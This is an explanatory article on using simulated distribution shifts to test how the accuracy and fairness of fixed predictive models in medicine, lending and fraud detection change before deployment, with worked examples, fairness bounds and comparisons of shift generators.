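# Simulated shift tests for the fairness and performance of predictive models before deployment

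## What a simulated shift test does

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past records, that uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known. A hospital may use one to predict which patients will develop kidney failure, and a bank to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The facts are the model's features, written X, and the thing to predict is the outcome, written Y. The rule stays fixed after training, so the same features give the same score until someone retrains the model.

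Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, a random portion of the records kept out of training. This check assumes that the people on whom others later use the model come from the same population as the training examples, an assumption that Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) call crucial in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. A random split ensures this only for the test set, not for next year's patients. The paper's example is a 2017 contest in which entrants predicted lung cancer diagnoses from CT scans. The people scanned had to meet many criteria, such as being a smoker and having had no recent pneumonia. The winning model could therefore mistake another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital, however well it did on held-out scans.

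In a simulated shift test, developers keep the model as it is, alter the test data in a controlled way, and measure how the model's accuracy and fairness (how differently it treats groups such as women and men) change. They do this before anyone relies on the model. The main question about the method is how far its findings still hold once the model is in use.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that happens over time. Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

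In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the outcome's dependence on them, P(Y|X), stays the same. Dockès and colleagues give an example from radiology in which researchers discard noisy CT images before training, but the hospital has to read noisy images too. The hospital's mix of images therefore differs from the training mix, but any given image still implies the same tumour size.

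Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Researchers often create this shift themselves. To study a rare disease, they may recruit as many patients as healthy people, which makes the disease far more common in their data than in a clinic. Medical papers tend to call label shift "prior probability shift".

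Under concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of models that forecast the course of Covid-19 from symptoms and imaging at admission. Vaccination and new variants changed how severe a case with the same symptoms and images was likely to become.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "demographic shift" for a change in groups' shares of the population while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. Suppose a lender launches a phone app and the share of applicants under thirty doubles. If incomes and repayment rates within each age group stay the same, the shift is purely demographic.

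A real shift can combine these types or affect only one group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a hospital whose model met its fairness criterion on 2019 data. By 2023 the disease had become much more common in one demographic group and no more common in the others. This is label shift within one group, and the groups' shares could easily change at the same time. Definitions of the types also vary. Wan and colleagues count any change in the features as covariate shift, even when P(Y|X) changes too, because the two often change together in clinics. The narrower definition, which requires P(Y|X) to stay the same, is more useful for a simulation because whoever writes the simulation has to decide what to hold constant.

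### Measures of performance and fairness

Most models return a score, which users turn into a yes-or-no prediction by setting a threshold. Developers can then choose from several measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all yes-or-no predictions that are correct |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it |
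| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies |
| True-positive rate | Share of people with the outcome who get a positive prediction |
| False-positive rate | Share of people without the outcome who get a positive prediction |
| Positive predictive value | Share of people with a positive prediction who have the outcome |
| Demographic parity gap | Difference between groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction |
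| Equalized odds | Requirement that true-positive and false-positive rates be equal across groups |

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Its positive predictive value is only 47%, because 90 of the 170 flags are wrong. Its accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a model flagging nobody would reach.

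AUROC and calibration describe the scores before anyone applies a threshold. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of patients an average risk of 0.4, about 40% of them will have the outcome. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would not change it, but would make a calibrated model underestimate risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, recommends using AUROC to measure discrimination (how well the scores separate people with and without the outcome) and assessing calibration separately.

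Different fairness criteria can require quite different decisions from the same scores. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) showed this with FICO scores, American credit scores that run from 300 to 850, with 620 a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Demographic parity uses a separate cutoff for each group so that the same fraction of every group qualifies. Equalized odds instead compares error rates across groups, separately for people who repay and people who default. In the paper's calculation, a single race-blind cutoff kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

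Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. On FICO data, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports a classifier with an accuracy of 88%. Among the applicants it predicted would repay, 91% of white applicants and 79% of Black applicants did. A shift test therefore needs results by group, and on more than one measure, because not all measures respond to the same shifts.

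### The steps of a test

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a hospital example that can illustrate the whole procedure. A model uses a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and any test result to estimate whether the patient has a disease. Whether a test was ordered is itself informative, because doctors do not order tests at random.

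1. **Name a plausible change.** Here the hospital revises its policy on whom to test. This has to come from people who know the setting. The biology of the disease has not changed, yet for the model this is a concept shift: a test order now implies a different chance of disease.

2. **Choose a shift generator**, a procedure that turns the original data into data with a specified shift of a specified size. Thams and colleagues take the log-odds of a test order, given age and disease, and add a number δ. Patients' ages and the disease rate at each age stay as they were. A scenario consists of one or more generators, each with a chosen size, so developers could combine the new testing policy with an ageing population, provided that they can vary the two independently.

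3. **Set the severities**, meaning the sizes at which to run the generator. At δ = 0 the data are unchanged and the result is the ordinary held-out score. For patients who had an even chance of a test, δ = 1 raises that chance to 73% and δ = −1 lowers it to 27%. The range needs limits. If sick and healthy patients each have their own δ and nothing restrains either, the worst case for the model is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

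4. **Produce the shifted data.** In this example nobody has to invent a patient, because weights on the existing records are enough. At δ = 1, a tested patient from the even-chance group counts 1.46 times and an untested one 0.54 times. Other generators resample records, edit their features or create new ones.

5. **Score the unchanged model, overall and by group.** Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give a small case that shows why both are necessary. A model makes positive predictions for 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 70% to 50% as π goes from a quarter to three quarters. A bank that looked only at the total might think the model had become stricter, though its treatment of each group had not changed at all.

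6. **Compare the result with a limit fixed in advance.** Giguere and colleagues use the example of a false-positive rate below 20% for women. If a test gave 15% with no shift, 18% at a moderate severity and 23% at a high one, the model would pass at the moderate setting and fail at the high one. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, likewise score each of their tests as pass or fail against a value that its designers set beforehand. Otherwise it is tempting to settle on whatever limit the model happens to meet.

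A simulated shift test deals with a known shift pattern, meaning that developers specify the form of the change but may not know its size or date. Giguere and colleagues distinguish a "known" demographic shift, where the user can state the exact new proportions, from an "unknown" one, where the user can only place each proportion within an interval. Both count as known patterns here because only the groups' shares change. With an exact size, developers get one result per measure. With an interval, they can plot results across it or search it for the worst result. Passing the test is not evidence of how the model will perform under a different form of change.

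### Equal scores on held-out data, unequal results under shift

Much of the case for testing each model individually goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In it, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The usual held-out test then doesn't determine which of these models the developers get.

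Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier in standard use at the time, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices at the start of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the altered ones.

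Their hospital case is closer to the tests described above. The model predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood creatinine, which staff usually measure in a morning round, with extra samples for patients they are worried about. A model could therefore learn the hospital's routine as well as the patient's physiology. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions that had nearly equal scores on held-out data, then shifted the time of day in the test-set records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. For two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes altered decisions mostly at different times and for different patients.

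The evidence on fairness was weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, all produced by the same procedure, varied more in their accuracy on one of the darker skin types than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03). Noise could explain the variation on the three other types examined. D'Amour and colleagues called this analysis exploratory. Still, an auditor using that test set would have found larger gaps between skin types in some copies than in others.

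These models date from 2020 or earlier, and their scores are only of historical interest, but the reasoning does not depend on them. When several solutions fit the training data equally well, a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so developers have to repeat the test after retraining.

### Monitoring, attacks and validation on new data

Monitoring starts after launch and deals with shifts that have actually occurred. It is difficult because outcomes arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn who defaults. Teams therefore often watch the features instead, but a detected change in the features does not show whether the model has become worse. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) combine monitoring with simulated testing by reproducing a shift they have observed, rather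 than one they anticipate, on older data with known outcomes. They also found that the estimates generally improved when they separated real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, since either can produce the same shift.

An adversarial attack starts from a model's weak points. In a mathematical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues computed a small shift against one trained model that tripled its error but barely affected another model trained in the same way. Such a shift need not correspond to anything that happens in hospitals or banks. The distinction between adversarial attacks and simulated shift tests is not perfectly sharp, because Thams and colleagues also search for the most damaging δ, though only within bounds that someone has judged plausible. Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow only real examples in their tests, excluding synthetic and adversarial ones, arguing that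 a bad actor could otherwise construct a test to give any verdict. Someone could misuse a shift generator in the same way, which is a good reason to publish the generator and its severities before anyone sees the results.

Validation on a new real dataset, from another hospital or a later year, exposes the model to a natural shift, meaning one that exists between real datasets rather than one that is simulated. The new data reflect all the differences between the two settings, including ones no developer would have thought to simulate. But nobody can set the severity of the shift or change one thing at a time. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) reports that skin-lesion classifiers that did well on their original test set failed a standard tolerance on a demographically different one, and argues that evidence from real populations should outweigh simulated outcomes. That seems right where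 such data exist, but Dockès and colleagues warn that independent datasets can share a flaw. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated shifts with real ones, such as a change of scanner. In one set of comparisons, performance changed in the same direction under the simulated and real shifts for 83% of the combinations of model and shift. In another set, where several things shifted at once, the direction matched for all combinations.

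## Which fairness measures can move under which shifts

Some results of a simulated shift test are determined algebraically by the generator, whatever the model. For example, if the generator leaves the data within each group unchanged, no group's error rate can change. If a developer then reports that error rates were stable, that result was guaranteed in advance. These cases are worth working out before running the test.

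### Demographic shift

Demographic shift is the simplest case because the distribution of data within each group doesn't change. For a fixed model, each group's positive rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate therefore stay constant at every severity, and so do the gaps between groups. Only figures for the whole population can change.

In the earlier example from Taturyan and colleagues, the pooled positive rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. The general formula is r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀), where r₀ and r₁ are the two groups' positive rates and π is the second group's share of the population. As π goes from 0 to 1, the pooled rate moves from r₀ to r₁, here from 0.8 to 0.4, so its total change equals the demographic parity gap. Developers who have measured each group's positive rate on the original data can therefore draw the whole line without a simulation.

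Pooled accuracy also changes linearly, but the pooled true-positive rate usually does not. It is an average over people with the outcome, and a group's share of those people depends on both its size and its prevalence (how common the outcome is within it). Taturyan and colleagues therefore use a separate perturbation for equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true-positive rates. They vary the second group's share among people with the outcome and leave people without the outcome unchanged. The pooled true-positive rate then changes linearly, and its full range equals the gap between the two groups' true-positive rates.

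This second perturbation changes how common the outcome is in both groups, so it is not a demographic shift. If two groups of 500 people each include 100 who have the outcome, raising the second group's share of those 200 people to 75% gives it 150 people with the outcome and 400 without. Its prevalence rises from 20% to 27%, while the first group's falls to 11%. The groups' positive rates will usually move as a result.

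Taturyan and colleagues use these results to define fairness as stability, meaning that no perturbation in a given set changes a model's predictions by more than a chosen amount. Demographic parity is then stability when group shares change, and equal opportunity is stability under the second perturbation. Individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions, is stability under small changes to one person's features. If a lender's model has a parity gap of 40 percentage points, its overall approval rate will move by four points whenever a group's share moves by ten.

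Stability alone is a weak requirement, since a model that approves everyone is perfectly stable. The equivalence also holds only when the group shares are all that changes. Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on Californian data and applied them to 11 other states with different racial compositions. Even the model they had designed for stability did not have a completely constant positive rate across the states, and they note that the differences between states did not exactly match their perturbation.

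Within-group rates can also move if the shift and the fairness measure use different attributes, which Giguere and colleagues allow for. Suppose a model approves 20% of women and 40% of men in one racial group, and 30% of both sexes in another. With equal numbers of men and women, both racial groups have an approval rate of 30%. If women come to make up 80% of each group, the first group's rate drops to 24% while the second's stays at 30%, a gap of six points. This is still a demographic shift by sex, because the proportions of women and men have changed but the data within each sex have not.

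### Label shift within one group

The screening model in the earlier example has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Suppose disease prevalence in one group falls from 30% to 10%, while ill patients and healthy patients each look the same to the model as before. The model still flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, but there are fewer ill people to flag.

| Per 1,000 people in the group | Prevalence 0.30 | Prevalence 0.10 |
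|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Positive rate | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.89 |

If a second group has the same error rates and its prevalence stays at 30%, the model still satisfies equalized odds, but the demographic parity gap grows from zero to 14 percentage points and the gap in positive predictive value grows from zero to 30. Accuracy in the affected group rises slightly, because the model is better at recognising healthy people than sick ones and the group now has more healthy people.

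Asiaee and Aryan give the general formulas. Writing p for a group's prevalence, TPR for its true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate:

- Positive rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR
- Positive predictive value = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The positive rate is linear in prevalence p, with slope TPR − FPR. In the example the slope is 0.7, so each ten-point fall in prevalence lowers the positive rate by seven points. Positive predictive value follows a curve, falling by 11 points as prevalence drops from 30% to 20% and by another 20 points as it drops from 20% to 10%. A test that includes only a few mild shifts could easily fail to show how steep the curve becomes.

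The group's AUROC stays the same because it compares ill people with healthy people, and the mix of patients within each set has not changed. However, the model is no longer calibrated for the group. By Bayes' rule, the fall in prevalence from 30% to 10% multiplies every patient's odds of disease by about 0.26, so a patient whose predicted risk of 50% was accurate before the shift now has a true risk of about 21%.

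Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model generally cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences, unless both groups' positive rates happen to change by the same amount. For example, if the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is 0.7 in one group and 0.35 in the other, prevalence has to change by twice as many percentage points in the second group as in the first. Their formula contradicts their remark that equal proportional changes in prevalence also preserve parity. Suppose one group has a prevalence of 40%, a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and another has 20%, 0.86 and 0.16. Both have a positive rate of 30%, but halving both prevalences gives positive rates of 20% and 23%.

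These results depend on P(X|Y) staying the same within each group. Asiaee and Aryan consider that most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes, rather than how features relate to outcomes. If a disease becomes rarer and the remaining cases are milder, the model may well miss a larger share of them. Its true-positive rate would then fall after deployment, even though it could not fall in the simulation, which holds P(X|Y) fixed.

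### Covariate shift and concept shift

A true-positive rate is an average over everyone with the outcome, some of whom are easier to recognise than others. Covariate shift can change the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose half of a group's patients have clear symptoms and an 80% risk of disease, and half have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly and flags patients whose risk is above 50%. Among 1,000 of these patients, it flags the 400 ill people with clear symptoms and misses the 100 with vague ones, so its true-positive rate is 80%.

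If the share with clear symptoms now falls to 20% and the risks stay the same, the model catches 160 ill people and misses another 160. Its true-positive rate falls to 50%, and its false-positive rate falls from 20% to 6%. If this happens in only one of two groups that started out alike, their true-positive rates will differ by 30 points, which violates equalized odds. The model stays calibrated here because it assigns the right risk to every kind of patient. A model that was right only on average across several kinds of patient could lose its calibration.

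In an example of concept shift, the original half-and-half mix stays the same, but the risk for patients with vague symptoms rises from 20% to 40%, perhaps because of a new variant. The model flags the same people as before, so the positive rate and the demographic parity gap cannot change. But the true-positive rate falls to 67% because the model now misses 200 ill people instead of 100. A hospital that monitored only the features and predictions would see no change.

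*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives general conditions under which fairness carries over to a new site. Demographic parity carries over if the features the model uses have the same distribution within each group. Equalized odds carries over if they have the same distribution within each combination of group and outcome. A hospital can check the first condition using records without outcomes, but it needs outcomes from the new site to check the second. Before deployment, a claim that error rates will stay the same therefore has to rest on knowledge of the setting.

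In their flu example, a model predicts flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature, and sites differ in how they measure temperature and in their mix of ages. On simulated data, a model that used all three features lost accuracy as these differences grew. A model without temperature kept its accuracy but violated equalized odds by more, so stable accuracy did not indicate fairness. Singh and colleagues could restore fairness by adding constraints in training, but their method excludes shifts in direct causes of the outcome, such as exposure. Those shifts can change which people within a group fall ill, as in the example of clear and vague symptoms.

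The table below shows how fairness measures can change under each shift, both within each group and in the gaps between groups. It leaves out pooled figures. It assumes that the model and its thresholds stay fixed, that each shift happens alone, that the groups whose shares change are the ones being compared, and that the figures are exact population values.

| | Demographic shift | Label shift within groups | Covariate shift within groups | Concept shift within groups |
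|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held constant in each group** | Features and outcomes together | Features, given the outcome | Outcome, given the features | Distribution of the features |
| **Positive rate; demographic parity gap** | Fixed | Can move; each rate is linear in prevalence | Can move | Fixed |
| **True- and false-positive rates; equalized odds** | Fixed | Fixed | Can move | Can move |
| **Positive predictive value** | Fixed | Can move, along a curve | Can move | Can move |
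| **AUROC** | Fixed | Fixed | Can move | Can move |
| **Calibration** | Fixed | Can move | Fixed if the score is the true risk for all features; otherwise can move | Can move |
| **Accuracy** | Fixed | Can move, linearly in prevalence | Can move | Can move |

### Guarantees when group shares are uncertain

The formulas above require an exact shift, but developers often know only a range of possible shifts. Several researchers have derived guarantees that hold for every shift within stated limits. Someone still has to supply those limits, and very wide limits may make the guarantee useless.

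For demographic shift, Giguere and colleagues developed Shifty, a family of training algorithms. The user chooses a fairness measure and its limit, names the attribute whose distribution may change, and gives each group's new share, exactly or as an interval. In the published version, the algorithm trains a candidate model on half the data. It then reweights the other half to the new shares and calculates a high-confidence upper bound on how unfair the model will be. If the shares are given as intervals, it searches within them for the shares that make this bound highest. If the bound exceeds the user's limit, it returns no model.

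At the 95% confidence level used in the experiments, the guarantee means that at most 5% of training runs should produce a model that is unfair after the shift. A run that returns no model counts as fair. The guarantee applies to the training procedure, so it does not mean that a particular finished model has a 95% probability of being fair.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the fairness measures compared Black and white people. The simulated shift cut one sex's share of the population from 32% to 15%. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% over 25 trials at each training-set size. Earlier algorithms of the same type, which assumed no shift, met the fairness limits on the original data but often broke them after the shift.

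With only 25 trials, the experiment is a rough check of a 5% failure rate. Even zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 11%. The failure rates of the competing methods also don't measure how far each method exceeded the limit. RFLearn, a method for fairness under covariate shift, exceeded the five-point demographic parity limit in every trial, both before and after the shift, but its average gap after the shift was only 1.75 points over the limit.

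Giguere and colleagues built both the training and the deployment data by resampling one fixed population, so that any failure would come from the algorithm, not from a wrong assumption about the shift. This is a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it cannot show whether real populations change in this way. They warn that the guarantee may fail if the data within each group change or if the new group shares fall outside the user's intervals. For example, in their experiments with an uncertain shift, the interval for the smaller sex's share ran from 16.2% to 66.1%, so the shift to 15% in their other experiment would fall just outside it.

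When Shifty's upper limit is too loose, the user gets no model. This happened often on records of 43,303 Brazilian university students when the fairness measure was equalized odds, equal opportunity or predictive equality, which compares one type of error across groups. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to strict fairness limits, and the competing algorithms also failed too often in these tests. Shifty's upper limit can also be loose because the method calculates a separate interval for each rate in a fairness measure and combines the intervals as if the rates were unrelated. The guarantee stays valid, but the final interval can be much wider than necessary.

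### Bounds when prevalence or features are uncertain

Chen, Raab and colleagues, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), derive bounds for an existing model instead of training a new one. The user has to know the kind of shift, the model's rates in each group, and a limit on how far each group's data can move. For label shift and two groups, the bound is:

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + the sum over groups of (largest change in prevalence × |TPR − FPR|)

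In the screening example, one group's prevalence changed by 0.20 and TPR − FPR was 0.7, so the bound on the new gap is 0.14, which equals the gap that appeared. If both groups' prevalences could change by 0.20, the bound would be 0.28. The gap would reach 0.28 if one prevalence rose by that much and the other fell by that much, but if both fell by 0.20, as they might in a general decline of the disease, it would stay at zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not depend on whether the groups move in the same direction. The bound is also larger for models that separate ill and healthy people well, because their positive rates respond more strongly to prevalence.

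No bound is necessary for equalized odds under label shift, since it cannot change. Under covariate shift, the parity bound adds the following term for each group:

√[β(1 − β) × variance of w]

Here β is the group's positive rate, and w is a weight for each kind of person, equal to that kind's new frequency in the group divided by its old one. The change in the positive rate equals the covariance between the model's predictions and the weights, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the example of clear and vague symptoms, the weights were 0.4 and 1.6 and β was 0.5, so the term was 0.30. The positive rate fell by 30 points, from 50% to 20%, so the bound was exact.

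The bound was exact because the model's decision depended on the feature that shifted. Otherwise it can be far too loose. Suppose the residents of one district go from 10% to 70% of a group, and the group is otherwise unchanged. The variance of w is then 4, and with β at 0.5 the term comes to 1, so the bound allows any parity gap. But the group's positive rate could not have moved by more than 33 points, and it would not have moved at all if the model's positive rate is the same in that district as elsewhere.

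Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million US census survey records from 2014 to 2018. Simple linear models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the parity gap compared women and men. Neither label shift nor covariate shift fitted the data exactly, but changes over time looked more like label shift, and differences between states looked more like covariate shift. In the examples of change over time in California and Texas, the label-shift bound was above the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, the parity bound was useful only for some of the thresholds the researchers tried. If both shifts occur together, adding the two bounds is not valid without further information about the data between the first change and the second.

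### Bounds on distance alone

A more general approach is to find the worst result among all populations within a certain distance of the present one, without specifying the kind of shift. The set of populations may have to be very large. Taturyan and colleagues calculate its size under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. If a group makes up 20% of the training data and the guarantee has to cover shares from 10% to 90%, the limit on the divergence must be at least 1.15. A set that wide also contains populations in which the features and outcomes within each group have changed drastically. The worst result comes from those populations, so it doesn't show what a change in group shares would do.

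*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) presents an audit that finds the largest fairness gap that any population within a Wasserstein distance δ of the original could produce. Wasserstein distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving a record means changing its features. The audit assumes the recorded groups and outcomes are correct and holds them fixed, so every population it considers has the same group shares and the same prevalence in each group. It therefore excludes demographic shift and label shift. It covers changes in the features of people with a given group and outcome, such as when a lender starts recording income differently.

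The calculation concentrates on people near the decision boundary, whose predictions are the easiest to reverse. In the simplest version, every record can move by at most δ. If 3% of one group lie within δ below the boundary and 4% of the other lie within δ above it, the gap widens by seven points in the first group's favour in the worst-case population. Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quicker bound, which divides the share of the whole population near the boundary by the share of the smaller group. If 2% of people are near the boundary, the bound allows the gap to widen by four points when the groups are equal in size, but by 40 points when one group is 5% of the population. For equalized odds, the bound divides by the share of the smallest combination of group and outcome. If only a tenth of the 5% group has the outcome, the bound exceeds 100 points and is uninformative, though the full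 calculation may still give a usable answer.

The user must also choose the radius δ and a way to measure distance between people, since the mathematics does not determine either. Choosing a distance measure means deciding, for example, how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income. Ehyaei and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 home-equity credit applications, trained a model on each and ran the audit with δ = 0.01. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap was usually larger than the model's gap on the full dataset. Because the samples came from that dataset, the experiment tested protection against sampling error, and a radius of 0.01 may be far too small for a real change in who applies for credit.

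## Choosing shift generators that can be varied independently

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by ten points in a scenario where patients are older, the disease is more common and laboratory tests are done less often. The developers know that the model has a weakness, but not which change exposed it. To find out, they need generators that can vary each factor while holding the others fixed.

Two other kinds of independence matter. If the developers trained or tuned the model on a generator's output, a good result under that generator is weak evidence about other shifts. And if they choose the scenarios themselves, they can avoid the ones they expect the model to fail.

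### Changing one part of the data-generating process

The hospital example from Thams and colleagues has four variables: age, disease, test order and test result. One way to write their joint distribution is as a product of four factors:

P(age) × P(disease | age) × P(order | age, disease) × P(result | age, disease, order)

Each factor describes something that could change separately: who comes to the hospital, who falls ill, what doctors decide and what the laboratory measures. A new testing policy changes only what doctors decide, and developers can combine it with an ageing population, which changes only who comes to the hospital. A structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and noise, provides this kind of factorization.

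Other factorizations are just as valid mathematically but less useful for simulation. Thams and colleagues give this one:

P(disease) × P(order | disease) × P(age, result | order, disease)

Changing only the second factor to simulate a new testing policy also changes the patients' ages. Suppose half of the ill patients are old, and doctors test 80% of the old ones and 40% of the young ones, or 60% overall. Two thirds of the tested patients are then old, but only a quarter of the untested ones. If a generator raises the tested share to 90% and keeps those two proportions, old people make up 62.5% of ill patients instead of 50%, a change that no testing policy could cause. Developers can still calculate the model's loss on such data, but the result does not describe a hospital with a new policy.

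Changing one factor can change overall totals even when the other factors are held constant. Suppose half of all patients are old, and 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have the disease, so prevalence is 20%. If a generator raises the share of old patients to 70%, prevalence rises to 24%. This rise is correct, because an older population with the same risk at each age would have more disease.

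Adding a label shift generator that raises prevalence to 40% by giving ill patients more weight would interfere with the ageing generator. The label shift generator holds P(age | disease) constant, whereas the ageing generator holds P(disease | age) constant, so each changes what the other has set. If the ageing generator runs first, the final population is 74% old with a prevalence of 40%. If it runs second, the population is 70% old with a prevalence of 44%. Running two generators in both orders and comparing the data is therefore a quick check for interference. The developers could avoid the problem by raising the disease risk at each age instead, which keeps both generators within one factorization. But the second change would then be a concept shift rather than a label shift, so they would have to decide which of the two shifts they expect.

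### Three injection designs from 2026

Three recent benchmarks for evaluating monitoring tools inject shifts into real records. Developers could also use the same generators to test a fixed model.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a data stream changes. They shuffled each of seven real datasets to break up any drift already in it, then picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and applied one generator to the records after it. They did this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, with abrupt and gradual versions. In the gradual version, the chance of altering a record rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a transition period.

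Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, studied fraud monitoring, where the true outcome may arrive months after the decision. Solozobov divided 590,540 online transactions over 182 days into six windows, trained a simple model on the first, and altered the other five with increasing severity. One scenario added noise to three features, another relabelled frauds as legitimate, and a third combined noise with relabelling.

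Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used about 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The data has no real outcome, so they created labels from two rules, one based on visual similarity and the other on textual similarity. When the drift begins, some rows switch from the first rule to the second, while the features in every row stay the same. The user sets the share of rows exposed to the change, the chance that an exposed row switches, and how the drift develops over time.

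The generators differ in how well they isolate one shift:

| Generator | Used by | Held constant | Single shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drop records of one class | Cerqueira and colleagues | P(X\|Y) | Yes, label shift |
| Drop records in which one feature exceeds its earlier median | Cerqueira and colleagues | P(Y\|X) | Yes, covariate shift |
| Relabel one class as another | Cerqueira and colleagues; Solozobov, for some frauds | P(X) | Concept shift, but class balance also changes |
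| Switch rows to a different labelling rule | Pullu and colleagues | P(X) | Concept shift, but class balance also changes |
| Put features in a different order | Cerqueira and colleagues | P(Y) | No, P(X) and P(Y\|X) both change |
| Add noise to features | Solozobov | P(Y) | No, P(X) and P(Y\|X) both change |

The two relabelling designs change class balance because prevalence is the average of P(Y|X) across the population. If the features stay fixed, a concept shift leaves prevalence unchanged only when the increases and decreases in P(Y|X) cancel out. In the fraud scenario all the changes were decreases, and the fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last window, compared with 3.4% in the unaltered data.

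Relabelling transactions in Solozobov's study changed both the class balance and what fraud looks like, which makes the result hard to interpret. Solozobov measured the model by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and true-positive rate. In the last window it was 0.142 without relabelling and 0.008 with it. The features were the same, so the model flagged the same transactions in both cases. If it had still caught the same share of the remaining frauds, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.01 because frauds were 17 times rarer. Nearly all of the decline could therefore come from class balance. Solozobov acknowledges that the scenario mixes the two shifts and that the study had no scenario in which only prevalence changed, which would have served as a control.

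In the Trendyol design, the first rule makes 22% of rows positive and the second 45%. At the stronger setting, 60% of rows are exposed and each has a 75% chance of switching to the second rule, so the positive share rises to about 32%. Pullu and colleagues note that their detectors, which use the labels as well as the features, can respond to this rise. Switching equal numbers of rows from positive to negative and from negative to positive would prevent the rise while still changing the relation between features and labels. Both kinds of row are available, since the rules disagree on 57% of rows and the two rates imply that about 40% are positive only under the second rule and 17% only under the first.

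It is less obvious that adding noise to a feature can change P(Y|X). The outcome still depends on the original value, not the noisy one, although Solozobov calls this covariate drift because the labels stay the same. Suppose half of all transactions are large, and 6% of large ones and 1% of small ones are fraudulent. If an error swaps "large" and "small" in a random fifth of the records, the fraud rate becomes 5% among transactions recorded as large and 2% among those recorded as small. P(Y|X) has changed, but P(X) has not, because half of the transactions are still recorded as large. To produce a true covariate shift, the generator would have to include more large transactions, with their real values and outcomes.

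The choice of generator can also determine which method wins a comparison, so testing with only one can mislead. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked 14 detectors on each type of drift. ABCD(X), which uses only the features, had an average rank of 1.0, the best possible, when the features abruptly changed order, but 13.1 when one class was abruptly relabeled as another.

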